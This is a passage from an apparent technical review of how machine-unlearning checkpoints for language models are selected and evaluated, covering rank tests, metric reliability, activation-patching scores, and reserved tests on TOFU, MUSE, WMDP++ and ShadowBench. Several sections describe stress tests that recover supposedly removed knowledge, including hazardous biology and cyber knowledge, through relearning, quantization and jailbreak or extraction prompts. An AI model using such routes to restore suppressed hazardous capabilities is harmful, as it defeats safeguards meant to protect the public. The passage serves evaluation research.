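The test worked well on models whose status was known. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, it always rejected the model that had not yet undergone unlearning, and it accepted the retrained model 44 times. It also excluded 498 of the 820 unlearned candidates. But it only detects too little forgetting, and just 28% of the 322 remaining candidates matched the level of a model that never learned the forget set, to within the variation between retrainings.

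The test also needs enough never-learned facts. With $m$ forget facts, $n$ never-learned facts, $K$ candidates and a significance level of $\alpha$, it can exclude a candidate only if

$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}$$

Yang and Yeung had four forget facts and up to 20 candidates, so at a level of 0.05 the left-hand side had to reach 400. With four never-learned facts it is only 70, so every candidate would have passed the test, however much it remembered. With sixteen it is 4,845. Adding such facts takes little work, because the developer only has to run the models on them.

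Choosing the best of the surviving models was harder. Yang and Yeung retaught each one the forget set, then measured how closely it matched the pre-unlearning model on other text. They combined this with a limit on damage to the retain set, but even the model retrained without the forget set met all their fixed thresholds in only 1 of 45 cases. They then reset the thresholds using the retrained model's results and the variation between retrainings. With the new thresholds, the procedure selected a model in 15 cases and selected none in the other 30. The selected models were 0.80 nats from the reference on held-out measures, compared with 5.17 for models picked by matching trained phrasings. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that this comparison favours their procedure, which optimises those measures directly. The procedure also no longer solves the original problem, because its thresholds now come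 from retrained models.

On TOFU, the rank test excluded all 16 candidates with every random seed. Yang and Yeung conclude that never-learned facts do not provide a usable threshold there, so TOFU, the field's most common testbed, is poorly suited to tuning by this method.

### Approximate and small-scale retraining

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) accepts several stand-ins when full retraining is impossible. If the forget set is fine-tuning data, a developer can repeat only the fine-tuning stage without it. Otherwise, they can retrain a smaller model or use the best checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. In each case, they should state what the stand-in represents and what it doesn't.

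*FIT to Forget* (2026) uses synthetic data to create stand-ins for the original and retrained models because the original training corpus is unavailable. It starts with synthetic forget and retain sets on which the model scores poorly, which confirms it hasn't already memorised them. It then trains one copy of the model on both sets and another on the retain set alone. Each successive deletion request would need a new reference model, so the paper estimates the intermediate baselines by linear interpolation.

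This suggests a way to use retrained models in selection without breaking Dorna and colleagues' rule. A developer could use a small synthetic forget set, where retraining is feasible, to find the settings that come closest to the retrained model, and then apply those settings to the real request. Other developers could reproduce the whole procedure. However, the settings may not transfer well to real facts, which were harder to remove than fictitious ones in Chew and colleagues' experiments.

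*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* estimates the retrained model from the fine-tuned model. It moves the weights part of the way back towards their values before fine-tuning, which weakens everything learned in that stage, and then uses brief re-learning to repair what the model should keep. The resulting model indicates the direction in which the retrained model lies, and the method uses that direction to guide unlearning.

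Like DCUE, this requires a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. That is realistic for private data added in fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues focus on such data because, they argue, pretraining data is generally public and rarely leads to deletion requests. But the New York Times lawsuit shows that publishers may also object to the use of their work in pretraining. If the forget set is scattered throughout the pretraining data, there may be no earlier checkpoint worth using.

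### Matching retraining or suppressing a capability

Whether selection needs a retrained reference model depends on the developer's goal. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, with a retrained model as the standard. Under this definition, a score that rewards only lower recall is incomplete.

The retrained model also sets the target for more general abilities. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that trained, without permission, on mathematical reasoning produced by another company's model. After unlearning, it might refuse every question from that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. Only a comparison with a model that never trained on the data could show how much of this ability should disappear.

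Other projects aim to stop a model from doing something, wherever it learned to do it. WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, measures hazardous knowledge by how accurately a model answers them, not by whether particular training documents were removed. If a retrained model could still explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an unlearned model that matched it would have failed. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression, along with RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people that does not use a retrained model.

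Selection for this aim can use the hazardous-knowledge score directly, with a limit on lost utility. WMDP's questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, which gives a stopping point without any retraining. This stopping point is approximate because, as Miao and colleagues note, a model can sometimes reason to the right option without having memorised the answer. Accuracy far below 25% would also be suspicious, since a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them consistently.

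Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model is the wrong target even for deletion requests, since it may invent an answer when it lacks the facts, or answer correctly because the same information appears in data the developer may keep. They reply that both behaviors are consistent with removing the influence of the forget set. A developer who wants the model to refuse in these cases is setting a policy on its answers, and should choose checkpoints by how well they follow that policy.

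MUSE measures both suppression and equivalence to retraining. Its PrivLeak metric compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, but lower ROUGE scores for memorization count as better without a direct comparison. A developer who tuned on those ROUGE scores would select for suppression, and PrivLeak would then test the chosen model for equivalence to retraining. A poor PrivLeak score would be a fair criticism if the developer had promised to remove the data's influence, but not if they had promised only that the model would stop reproducing the text.

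## Which metrics stay reliable once models are selected on them?

A developer who picks the candidate with the lowest extraction strength (ES) tends to pick one whose score overstates how much it has forgotten. How much harm this does depends on how often the metric is wrong. Four research groups have tested the reliability of unlearning metrics, and ES did better than any other metric that uses only a model's outputs in all three tests that included it. But none of the groups used a metric to pick the best of many candidates and then checked whether that candidate had really forgotten.

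### Separating trained from untrained models

Dorna and colleagues test 12 metrics on TOFU's forget10 task with Llama-3.2-1B. They first check whether a metric separates models with knowledge of the facts from models without it, a property they call faithfulness.

They trained two pools of 30 models. Models in the first pool learned the facts about the 20 forget-set authors from the original question-answer pairs, paraphrased answers or biographies. Models in the second pool never learned those facts, because they trained on the retain set alone or on the retain set plus either wrong answers to the forget-set questions or biographies of random celebrities. This variety should stop a metric from succeeding merely by detecting TOFU's format. They used five learning rates and two stopping points for each kind of data, which gave 30 models per pool.

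Faithfulness is the AUC for separating the two pools, which is the chance that a random model from the first pool gets a higher knowledge score than a random model from the second. The truth ratio scored 0.95, Min-K membership inference 0.93, ES 0.92, ROUGE 0.79, and paraphrased probability 0.71, the lowest.

Small differences in AUC mean little here, because an AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the 60 models were independent. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the test with pools of the same size. The truth ratio again reached 0.95, but ES fell to 0.89 and exact memorization from 0.90 to 0.82.

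### Stability after quantization and relearning

The other property is robustness, which Dorna and colleagues measure by changing an unlearned model and scoring it again. One change is quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits to save memory. Quantization adds no information about the forget set, so if a knowledge score rises afterwards, the knowledge was probably there all along and the metric had missed it. With $m$ as the score, the formula should be

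$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\, 1\right)$$

A model whose ES rises from 0.10 to 0.20 would get $Q = 0.5$.

The preprint inverts this fraction. It labels the score before the change $m^a$ and the score after it $m^b$, then divides $m^b$ by $m^a$. That formula would give the maximum score to the model whose ES doubled, which contradicts the preprint's statement that a robust metric should not rise. Lee, Kim and Jo restate the formula as before divided by after, so the labels are almost certainly swapped.

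The second change is relearning, one epoch of training on the forget set. Any model will learn something from this, so the retrained model sets the standard:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{m^{\text{retrained}}_{\text{after}} - m^{\text{retrained}}_{\text{before}}}{m^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{after}} - m^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{before}}},\, 1\right)$$

If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast, which suggests that it still retained some of them. Swapping the labels does not change $R$ because it reverses the sign of both gains. Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

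Dorna and colleagues started from roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they dropped models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models whose score on that metric missed the cut-off for unlearning. That cut-off was the value that best separated the two pools in the faithfulness test. For quantization, they used only models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where quantization is most effective at restoring knowledge.

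| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Min-K membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

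Min-K separates the pools well but is not robust to quantization or relearning. Dorna and colleagues cite a result from Zhang and colleagues in which a model passed PrivLeak, MUSE's Min-K measure, but failed it after quantization. The truth ratio is robust to quantization but not to relearning.

Paraphrased probability has the lowest faithfulness of the 12 metrics, but its overall score of 0.73 made it one of the four used in the forgetting score. Answer probability and ROUGE on paraphrased answers each scored 0.72 and were left out. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean, so its lowest component has the most influence on it. When that component is paraphrased probability, the least faithful metric has the most influence on which checkpoint is selected during tuning.

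The robustness figures also come from different sets of models, because each metric has its own cut-off. If only the most thoroughly unlearned models met one metric's cut-off, its robustness test would be easier than that of a metric with a lenient cut-off.

### Does the order of the models survive?

Wang and colleagues ran an earlier test with a different criterion. They considered it unrealistic to expect a score to stay the same after an attack, so they required only a linear relationship between the scores before and after, which would keep the models in the same order. They measured this with the Pearson correlation across two language models, three forget-set sizes and four unlearning methods.

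The four interventions were a jailbreak prompt, brief relearning, random replacement of 5% of the tokens, and probing, which decodes a model's intermediate layers directly. Relearning changed the scores most, and ES was the most robust to it and ROUGE the least. ES also did best under probing, where the correlation for perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text) turned negative on data the model was meant to keep. Jailbreaks and token noise had less effect.

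Dorna and colleagues object that this test doesn't check whether a metric detects the knowledge. They also tried probing, but left it out because the probed models scored so badly on every metric that the results were useless.

For selection, though, the ranking of candidates is the right thing to test. If quantization raises every candidate's ES by 0.05, a developer will still choose the same one, although the increase would matter to a regulator reading the final score.

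However, a correlation over very different models overstates how well a metric orders similar ones. Wang and colleagues included everything from models that gradient ascent had wrecked to models that had barely changed. Suppose the correlation over the full range is $r$, and a developer's candidates have only a fraction $u$ of the full spread in scores. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, the correlation among those candidates is

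$$r_{\text{candidates}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $u = 0.2$, it falls to 0.52. A metric could therefore do very well in this test and still rank the best few candidates poorly.

### Measuring what remains inside the model

All these metrics are computed from a model's outputs. Lee, Kim and Jo propose the unlearning depth score (UDS), which tests whether the model's internal states still encode the fact. It uses activation patching, which copies one model's internal states into another while both process the same text.

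The method uses three models: the full model from before unlearning, the retrained model and the unlearned one. For each forget-set question, the evaluator marks the words that contain the fact, such as a name or a date, and records how probable the full model finds them. The evaluator then:

1. copies the retrained model's states at one layer into the full model and measures how far the log-probability of those words falls;
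2. repeats this for every layer, and keeps the layers where the fall is more than 0.05, since these are where the full model holds something the retrained model lacks;
3. does the same with the unlearned model's states, and compares the falls.

If the unlearned model has lost the fact, its states should do as much damage as the retrained model's. If they still carry it, the full model can go on to produce the answer. Let $D_l^{\text{ret}}$ and $D_l^{\text{unl}}$ be the falls at layer $l$. The score for one question is

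$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l D_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\left(D_l^{\text{unl}} / D_l^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l D_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

where clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model has lost as much as the retrained model never had, and 0 means that the fact is intact.

Lee, Kim and Jo give an example from an IdkDPO model. For an answer containing "historical fiction", the retrained model's states at layer 13 lowered the log-probability by 1.299, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299. The ratio is 0.23, so the unlearned model retained most of the fact at that layer. Over all layers, UDS was 0.209.

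Logit Lens, a simpler technique that decodes each layer's states directly with the full model's output layer, gave the same model 0.801 on the same fact. Unlearning can change how a model represents a fact so that the output layer can't decode it directly, but the layers in between can still use it. The fact then looks forgotten under Logit Lens, although only its representation has changed.

Lee, Kim and Jo tested UDS and 19 other metrics on 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods, again using forget10 and Llama-3.2-1B. UDS ranked first on faithfulness (0.971) and robustness (0.932). Logit Lens ranked second overall. ES ranked third and was the best of the metrics that use only model outputs.

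The design of the test favored UDS somewhat, because UDS uses a retrained model as its reference and the models in the untrained pool resemble that reference. This can't fully explain UDS's result, since another metric with the same reference, which compares the geometry of the models' internal states, had a faithfulness of only 0.648. UDS also reads the states through the later layers of an undamaged full model, so quantizing the unlearned model's own later layers has little effect on it.

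That same feature limits what UDS can establish. A low UDS means that the fact is still there to recover, but the deployed model won't necessarily give the answer to an outsider who questions it without access to the full model.

Lee, Kim and Jo report that one epoch of relearning quickly restores a model's ability to produce the forgotten answers, while UDS hardly changes. A developer who checked only UDS would miss this. The paper therefore goes too far in suggesting that UDS is so stable that developers could skip repeated stress tests and rely on the score measured before any change to the model.

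### Where the newer tests disagree

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a third test of this kind in *Open-MMUnlearning*, a framework for models that handle both images and text. They applied 13 metrics to LLaVA-1.5-7B and ranked BLEU first and ROUGE-L second. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the model's reply also occur in the reference answer. The test did not include ES or exact memorization, so it doesn't show that BLEU is better than either.

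| Overall score | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.85 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Min-K membership inference | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BLEU | not tested | not tested | 0.95 |
| UDS | not tested | 0.95 | not tested |

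ROUGE ranges from 0.46 to 0.92, and the main reason is not that it works better on images. The tests define robustness differently.

Lee, Kim and Jo changed the formulas because the original ones penalise only a rise in the score. Quantization can garble a model's writing and so lower its ROUGE score, whatever the model knows, and the original formula gives full marks for that. Their version penalises changes in both directions:

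$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|}{|m_{\text{after}}| + |m_{\text{before}}|}$$

They changed the relearning formula in the same way, so it now also lowers a metric's score when the unlearned model recovers more slowly than the retrained one. ROUGE's relearning score is 0.20 in their test, compared with 0.48 in the original.

The choice of models also affects the scores. Min-K's quantization score rose from 0.48 to 0.92. When a knowledge score rises after quantization, the new formula gives a higher value than the old one, turning $x$ into $2x/(1+x)$. If both figures are averages over models, this change could raise 0.48 to at most 0.65 on the same models, so most of the improvement must come from testing different ones. The models probably differ because Dorna and colleagues tested quantization only at the lowest learning rate, while Lee, Kim and Jo describe no such restriction.

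Chen and colleagues compute their quantization ratio on a scale where higher means more forgetting, which makes nearly every metric look stable. Suppose quantization raises a knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.15. The original formula gives 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. On the forgetting scale, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and the ratio is 0.85/0.95, or 0.89. Their quantization score of 0.99 for ROUGE-L therefore isn't comparable with the 0.93 in the original test.

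Their relearning formula matches the original one, but ROUGE-L still scored 0.96 on it. This may be because the models had little to relearn. When Chen and colleagues compared unlearning methods on the same benchmark, the model before unlearning correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the forget set, and the model that never saw the forget set correctly filled in 12.5%. If fine-tuning taught the models so little, relearning would not change their scores much.

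ES is the safest choice on this evidence. It ranked first among the output metrics in three tests with different criteria, although all three used TOFU and small or older models. The evidence for the truth ratio and ROUGE depends too much on the formula to support a recommendation.

### What the tests leave out

A robustness test that keeps only models which pass the metric is a mild form of selection. It checks whether a metric's favourable results can be trusted, and developers act on those results. But passing a threshold is much easier than being the best of 27 models. If half of the candidates pass, their average score is about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average for all candidates, while the best of 27 is about 2.0 standard deviations better. If errors are normally distributed, the metric's error makes up the same share of both figures, so it inflates the winner's score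 2.5 times as much as the average passing score.

The faithfulness test has a different limitation. It compares models that learned all the facts with models that never saw them, while a developer has to compare models that have all partly forgotten them. For example, a metric could give 0.9 to any model that knows more than half of the facts and 0.1 to every other model. Its AUC would be perfect, but it couldn't distinguish a model that had lost 60% of the facts from one that had lost them all.

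The trained models used to test faithfulness had not undergone unlearning, so a metric can score well on faithfulness without being tested on a model that still holds a fact but has stopped producing it. Selecting models by their outputs is likely to yield such models.

Lee, Kim and Jo tested some intermediate cases by scoring models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set. For the 1-billion-parameter model, UDS was 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. These results show that UDS tracks how many facts a model has never seen, but not that it can order models that have all half-forgotten the same facts. UDS is an average over questions, so scoring 0 for every fact a model had seen and 1 for every fact it hadn't would produce almost the same figures.

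Researchers could test this directly with the models that Dorna and colleagues released. They could take all the candidates from one method, note which one each metric ranks highest, and fine-tune every candidate on the forget set to measure how quickly it relearns. The best selection metric would be the one whose top-ranked candidate relearns at the rate closest to the retrained model's, without a large loss of utility. Relearning takes too much compute to run throughout a developer's search, and Dorna and colleagues recommend it for a final audit, but comparing the metrics would require running it only once for each candidate.

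UDS might be a good selection metric, and it is fast enough to use for selection, taking 19 seconds per model for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Only the first set of falls requires a retrained model. A developer who doesn't have one can still average the falls that the unlearned model's states cause. Lee, Kim and Jo found a rank correlation of 0.994 between this shortcut and the full score over their 150 models.

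The shortcut has a serious drawback for selection because it has no upper limit and so rewards damage, as ES does when it falls below the retrained model's level. The full score stops at 1, so a badly damaged model can only tie with a perfect one. The shortcut's close agreement with UDS is also weaker evidence for choosing among the top models. Although 96.7% of the models were within 10 places of their original rank, 10 places could separate the best candidate in a sweep from a mediocre one.

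### Selected models that had not forgotten

For each of the eight methods, Lee, Kim and Jo chose the configuration with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting, utility and resistance to membership inference, then measured its UDS. In their faithfulness test, a UDS of 0.77 best separated trained from untrained models.

| Method | Selection score | Resistance to membership inference | UDS |
|---|---|---|---|
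| AltPO | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.816 |
| NPO | 0.752 | 0.875 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | 0.733 | 0.816 | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| GradDiff | 0.686 | 0.789 | 0.515 |
| RMU | 0.631 | 0.711 | 0.667 |
| UNDIAL | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.871 |
| IdkNLL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

Six of the eight selected models fall below 0.77. NPO ranks second by the selection score, but its internal states look more like those of a model that knows the facts than those of one that doesn't. When Lee, Kim and Jo added UDS to the selection score and repeated the selection, the best NPO configuration had a higher learning rate and its UDS was 0.199 higher. The original sweep had included this better candidate, but it ranked lower on the output metrics.

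UNDIAL shows the opposite failure. It has the highest UDS, but membership inference easily distinguishes it from the retrained model. A developer who selected by UDS alone could end up with a model that has lost the facts but still allows an attacker to infer whose records were removed.

The averages can also hide large differences between questions. In one IdkNLL model, UDS was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for every other kind, including names and book titles. The model had learned not to give the names but had not forgotten them. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that learning to reply "I don't know" changes the model more deeply for yes-or-no questions because the reply partly contradicts a "yes", whereas it has no connection to a person's name.

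The comparison of methods by Chen and colleagues contains a plainer case. They chose each method's checkpoint by the mean of its forget quality and its utility. Their forget quality is an average of five measures and differs from TOFU's p-value of the same name. Two methods tied for first place overall, and one was MIP-Editor, which edits selected paths of neurons. These are its results on the forget set:

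| Model | Blanks filled correctly | Multiple-choice accuracy | ROUGE-L | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 13.5% | 38.8% | 0.242 | 0.687 |
| After MIP-Editor | 14.6% | 40.8% | 0.217 | 0.717 |
| Retrained model | 12.5% | 36.7% | 0.207 | 0.696 |

After unlearning, the model answered slightly more of the questions correctly than before. Its forget quality improved because of the truth ratio and two measures of distance from the retrained model. The problem is the forget quality scale, which places the model before unlearning only 0.009 below the retrained one. One of the distance measures, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, had separated the trained and untrained pools almost perfectly, with a faithfulness of 0.991. In this comparison, it was 0.140 for the model before unlearning and 0.150 for the retrained model, although lower is supposed to be better.

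Stress tests can mislead in the same way. Gradient ascent had the highest robustness score of the ten methods, 0.881, but its utility was only 0.066. In four example pairs that Chen and colleagues print, it did not give the answer to any forget-set question, but it also answered none of the retain-set questions, often repeating itself instead. Quantization or a jailbreak prompt is unlikely to extract a forgotten fact from a model that can no longer answer anything.

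## What should be kept back for the final evaluation?

A reserved test is one the developer runs only after choosing a checkpoint. It is most useful when it measures something the selection metric misses, because new questions alone do not correct that metric's errors.

| Reserved test | Failure it can catch | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New paraphrases | the model has lost only one wording of the answer | extra wordings of every question |
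| Indirect questions | the model avoids a name but still connects the facts | questions that describe the target without naming it |
| A different judge or answer format | the model has adapted to the way the developer scored it | a second judge, or free-form answers after tuning on multiple choice |
| Privacy scores | an attacker can tell which examples the developer removed | a matched holdout set, and often a retrained model |
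| Benign questions close to the topic | the model has lost harmless knowledge too | questions that a specialist has checked |
| Stress tests | the knowledge returns after a change to the model | the model's weights and extra compute |

### Indirect questions about a suppressed name

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested whether a model that has stopped answering questions about Elon Musk can still use what it knows about him. Their forget set had 300 question-answer pairs that mention him by name, while the reserved questions leave his name out. One reserved question describes "the subject" as the founder of the Boring Company and asks which of four statements is about the same person. The correct answer is that the subject provided the idea and money for SolarCity. The other three statements describe people of the same gender and roughly the same generation, which makes it harder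 to find the answer by elimination.

Maharjan and Liu ran each unlearning method at several learning rates for up to three epochs, then chose a checkpoint. To qualify, a checkpoint had to no longer produce Musk's name in reply to direct questions and still write coherent text, with a perplexity below 100 on general material. From those that qualified, they chose the one that assigned the lowest probability to the original answers, without using the indirect questions at any stage of the selection.

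Their main measure on those questions is the latent entity leakage rate (LELR), the share of questions for which the model names the target in its written reasoning:

$$\text{LELR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the reasoning on question } i \text{ contains a word or phrase from } T\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of indirect questions and $T$ is a set of identifying expressions, such as the target's full name. Maharjan and Liu used only questions that the original model had solved by naming Musk, so LELR and accuracy both start at 100%. These are their results for NPO on Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering:

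| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, direct questions about Musk | 0.311 | 0.112 |
| ROUGE, direct questions from the retain set | 0.272 | 0.102 |
| Perplexity of answers about Musk | 2.53 | 2,531 |
| Perplexity of retain-set answers | 3.21 | 466 |
| LELR | 100% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy, indirect questions about Musk | 100% | 64.9% |
| Accuracy, indirect questions about similar people | 100% | 75.8% |

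The model still named Musk in its reasoning on 92.2% of the questions, although the selection rule had required it to stop naming him in direct answers. The choice of questions cannot have inflated this figure, because the original model had solved all of them, so random variation could only lower the score.

The fall in direct ROUGE is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because ROUGE fell almost as far on the retain set. It was also just as low, at 0.100, in an NPO checkpoint whose perplexity on the answers about Musk had risen only from 2.53 to 2.75. Most of that drop must have a cause other than forgetting, perhaps a change in the form of the replies. Perplexity is better evidence that NPO suppressed the direct answers, although it also shows considerable damage to the retain set.

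The indirect questions also need a control. Accuracy fell by 35 points on questions about Musk, but it also fell by 24 points on questions about similar people, so only about 11 points of the loss were specific to him. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent reduced LELR to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on the similar people to 48.4%. A low leakage rate is weak evidence of forgetting when accuracy on similar people is also this low.

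LELR misses knowledge that the model uses without naming anyone. When Maharjan and Liu used NPO to make models forget less famous people, LELR was zero, but the models still answered 60% to 90% of the indirect questions correctly, far above chance. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy as well as LELR.

### A different judge or answer format

A developer who tunes on multiple-choice questions can keep free-form answers for the end. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored free-form answers by entailment, which measures how much the unlearned model's reply agrees with the facts in the original model's reply. Models unlearned with NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but very different entailment scores.

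The format also affects measured utility. NPO and RMU kept similar scores on multiple-choice exams, but NPO did much worse when the model had to follow written instructions or solve maths problems in its own words. In an example from Fan and colleagues, both unlearned models chose a wrong option, which would count as successful unlearning, but they produced nonsense when asked to write an answer.

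The case for changing the judge is similar. If a language model scored the answers during tuning, a second judge from another developer could expose some of the first judge's systematic errors, and a person could check a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree. The tests with unfamiliar readers in *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* follow the same idea, but none of the studies here measures how much changing the judge affects which checkpoint is chosen.

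### Benign questions close to the forgotten topic

Unlearning can remove harmless knowledge that is closely related to the target. WMDP's usual utility check is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and few of its questions are about microbiology or computer security. A model could lose most of its knowledge of either field with little effect on its MMLU score.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP to WMDP++ by adding 100 benign "boundary questions" about biology and 100 about cybersecurity. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous questions in each field into 25 categories, then wrote four safe questions for each category. WMDP++ also has a worst-case score, which is the model's highest accuracy on the hazardous questions across several attempts to recover the unlearned knowledge.

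Diamant and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU, or used weights that other researchers had published. Neither new score influenced their choices, so both served as reserved tests. These are some of the biology results, in per cent:

| Model | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, worst case | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
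| Llama-3-8B before unlearning | 69.1 | n/a | 60.1 | 100 |
| with RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| with SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 65.9 | n/a | 58.7 | 98 |
| with RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| with NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| with SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |

RMU on Zephyr shows why a general exam is not enough. MMLU accuracy fell by about 1 point overall and by about 3 on the high-school and college biology questions, but accuracy on the boundary questions fell by 51. With 100 questions the standard error is at most 5 points, so chance cannot explain a drop of that size, though it could easily explain the difference between 26% and 29%.

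The boundary questions may be easier than Diamant and colleagues intended. They asked for PhD-level questions, yet Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning, compared with 74.7% of MMLU's school and college biology questions. Perhaps the wording of the options gives the answers away. The unlearned models have clearly lost something, but the loss might be smaller or larger on harder questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology questions, including GPT-5.2, which had written them.

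### Stress tests as a late audit

Dorna and colleagues treat stress tests such as relearning as a late audit because they need access to the model's weights and use extra compute. An outside evaluator may not have the weights, but the developer does, so for selection the main obstacle is the compute required, which depends on the size of the model. Dorna and colleagues say an experiment with their 1-billion-parameter model takes 15 minutes. At that rate, relearning all 27 candidates from one method would take about seven hours on one GPU. Doing the same for a model hundreds of times larger would take far more compute.

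The argument against leaving robustness until the final evaluation is that a developer may choose a fragile checkpoint and learn of the problem only when the search is over. WMDP++ gives some support for this. On Zephyr, the five unlearned biology models rank in almost opposite order by direct accuracy and by worst-case accuracy (rank correlation −0.8). NPO has the lowest direct accuracy, 25.3%, but its worst-case accuracy is 51.7%. On Llama-3-8B the correlation is 0.1. Each comparison covers only five models, and it compares different methods, while a developer often has to choose among checkpoints from one method.

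The worst-case score leaves out the plain question, so SimNPO on Zephyr scores 41.4% in the "worst case" but 45.6% when asked directly. The score should be the maximum over every way of asking, including the plain one. It also favours broken models, as Chen and colleagues' robustness score did. In the cybersecurity tests, RMU on Llama-3-8B has the best worst-case score, 26.6%, but it also scores only 23% on MMLU and 25% on the boundary questions, so it performs at about chance level on all three.

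A method can also do well on one form of robustness and badly on another. Fan and colleagues tested their 12 methods in four ways.

- **Relearning on the forget set.** GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally held up better than RMU and methods that train the model to refuse.
- **Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.** The order could reverse, with RMU more robust than NPO on multiple-choice questions. Relearning on the forget set was the harsher test overall.
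- **Quantization.** RMU-type and refusal methods lost some accuracy on the hazardous questions but much more on MMLU, which could pass for better forgetting if nobody checked utility. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO changed little.
- **Prompts designed to extract the knowledge.** GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO were again generally more robust than RMU-type methods. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had damaged the model's ability to write answers.

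Methods with a defence built into training were usually more robust in all of these tests, with one exception among the four that Fan and colleagues tried.

WMDP++ gives a different result for extraction through prompts, with RMU the most robust of the five methods on both models and well ahead of NPO. Both studies used WMDP's biology questions and a version of Llama-3-8B. The RMU checkpoint of that model in WMDP++ had lost a third of its MMLU score, which may explain part of the disagreement. The loss can't explain all of it, because RMU also did best on Zephyr, where its MMLU score was almost intact. A developer therefore can't infer a checkpoint's robustness from the method alone and has to test the checkpoint itself.

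One compromise is to shortlist three or four candidates by the ordinary selection metrics, run one kind of stress test on them, and keep another kind for the final evaluation. The two kinds should be as different as possible so that they are less likely to share errors. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to extraction through prompts tracked resistance to relearning more closely than it tracked resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. It would therefore be reasonable to test the shortlist with quantization or unrelated fine-tuning and keep relearning and extraction for the final evaluation.

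### An organiser that holds the test

Developers who hold their own reserved tests can look at them early, but in a competition the organiser can prevent this. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning contest with three kinds of documents: invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The organisers divided the 1,387 documents almost equally between a forget set and a retain set, then split each set into a public and a private part. Teams received the public parts, split 80:20 into training and validation data for tuning.

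Teams submitted code instead of the finished model that most machine-learning contests ask for, and the organisers ran it on the private sets within a time limit. An unlearning method needs to see the data it should remove, so teams would have needed the private sets to produce a finished model. A team with those sets could have trained a fresh model on the retain set alone and scored very well without unlearning anything.

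This design tests a method and its settings on a new deletion request, which can be a hard test. When Ramakrishna and colleagues ran their baseline methods with the same settings on two models, they removed too much from the 7-billion-parameter model and too little from the 1-billion-parameter one.

The final score was the arithmetic mean of three parts. The task score was a harmonic mean of 12 measures of how well the model completed documents and answered questions about them. The utility score was accuracy on MMLU. The privacy score came from a membership inference attack:

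$$\text{privacy} = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

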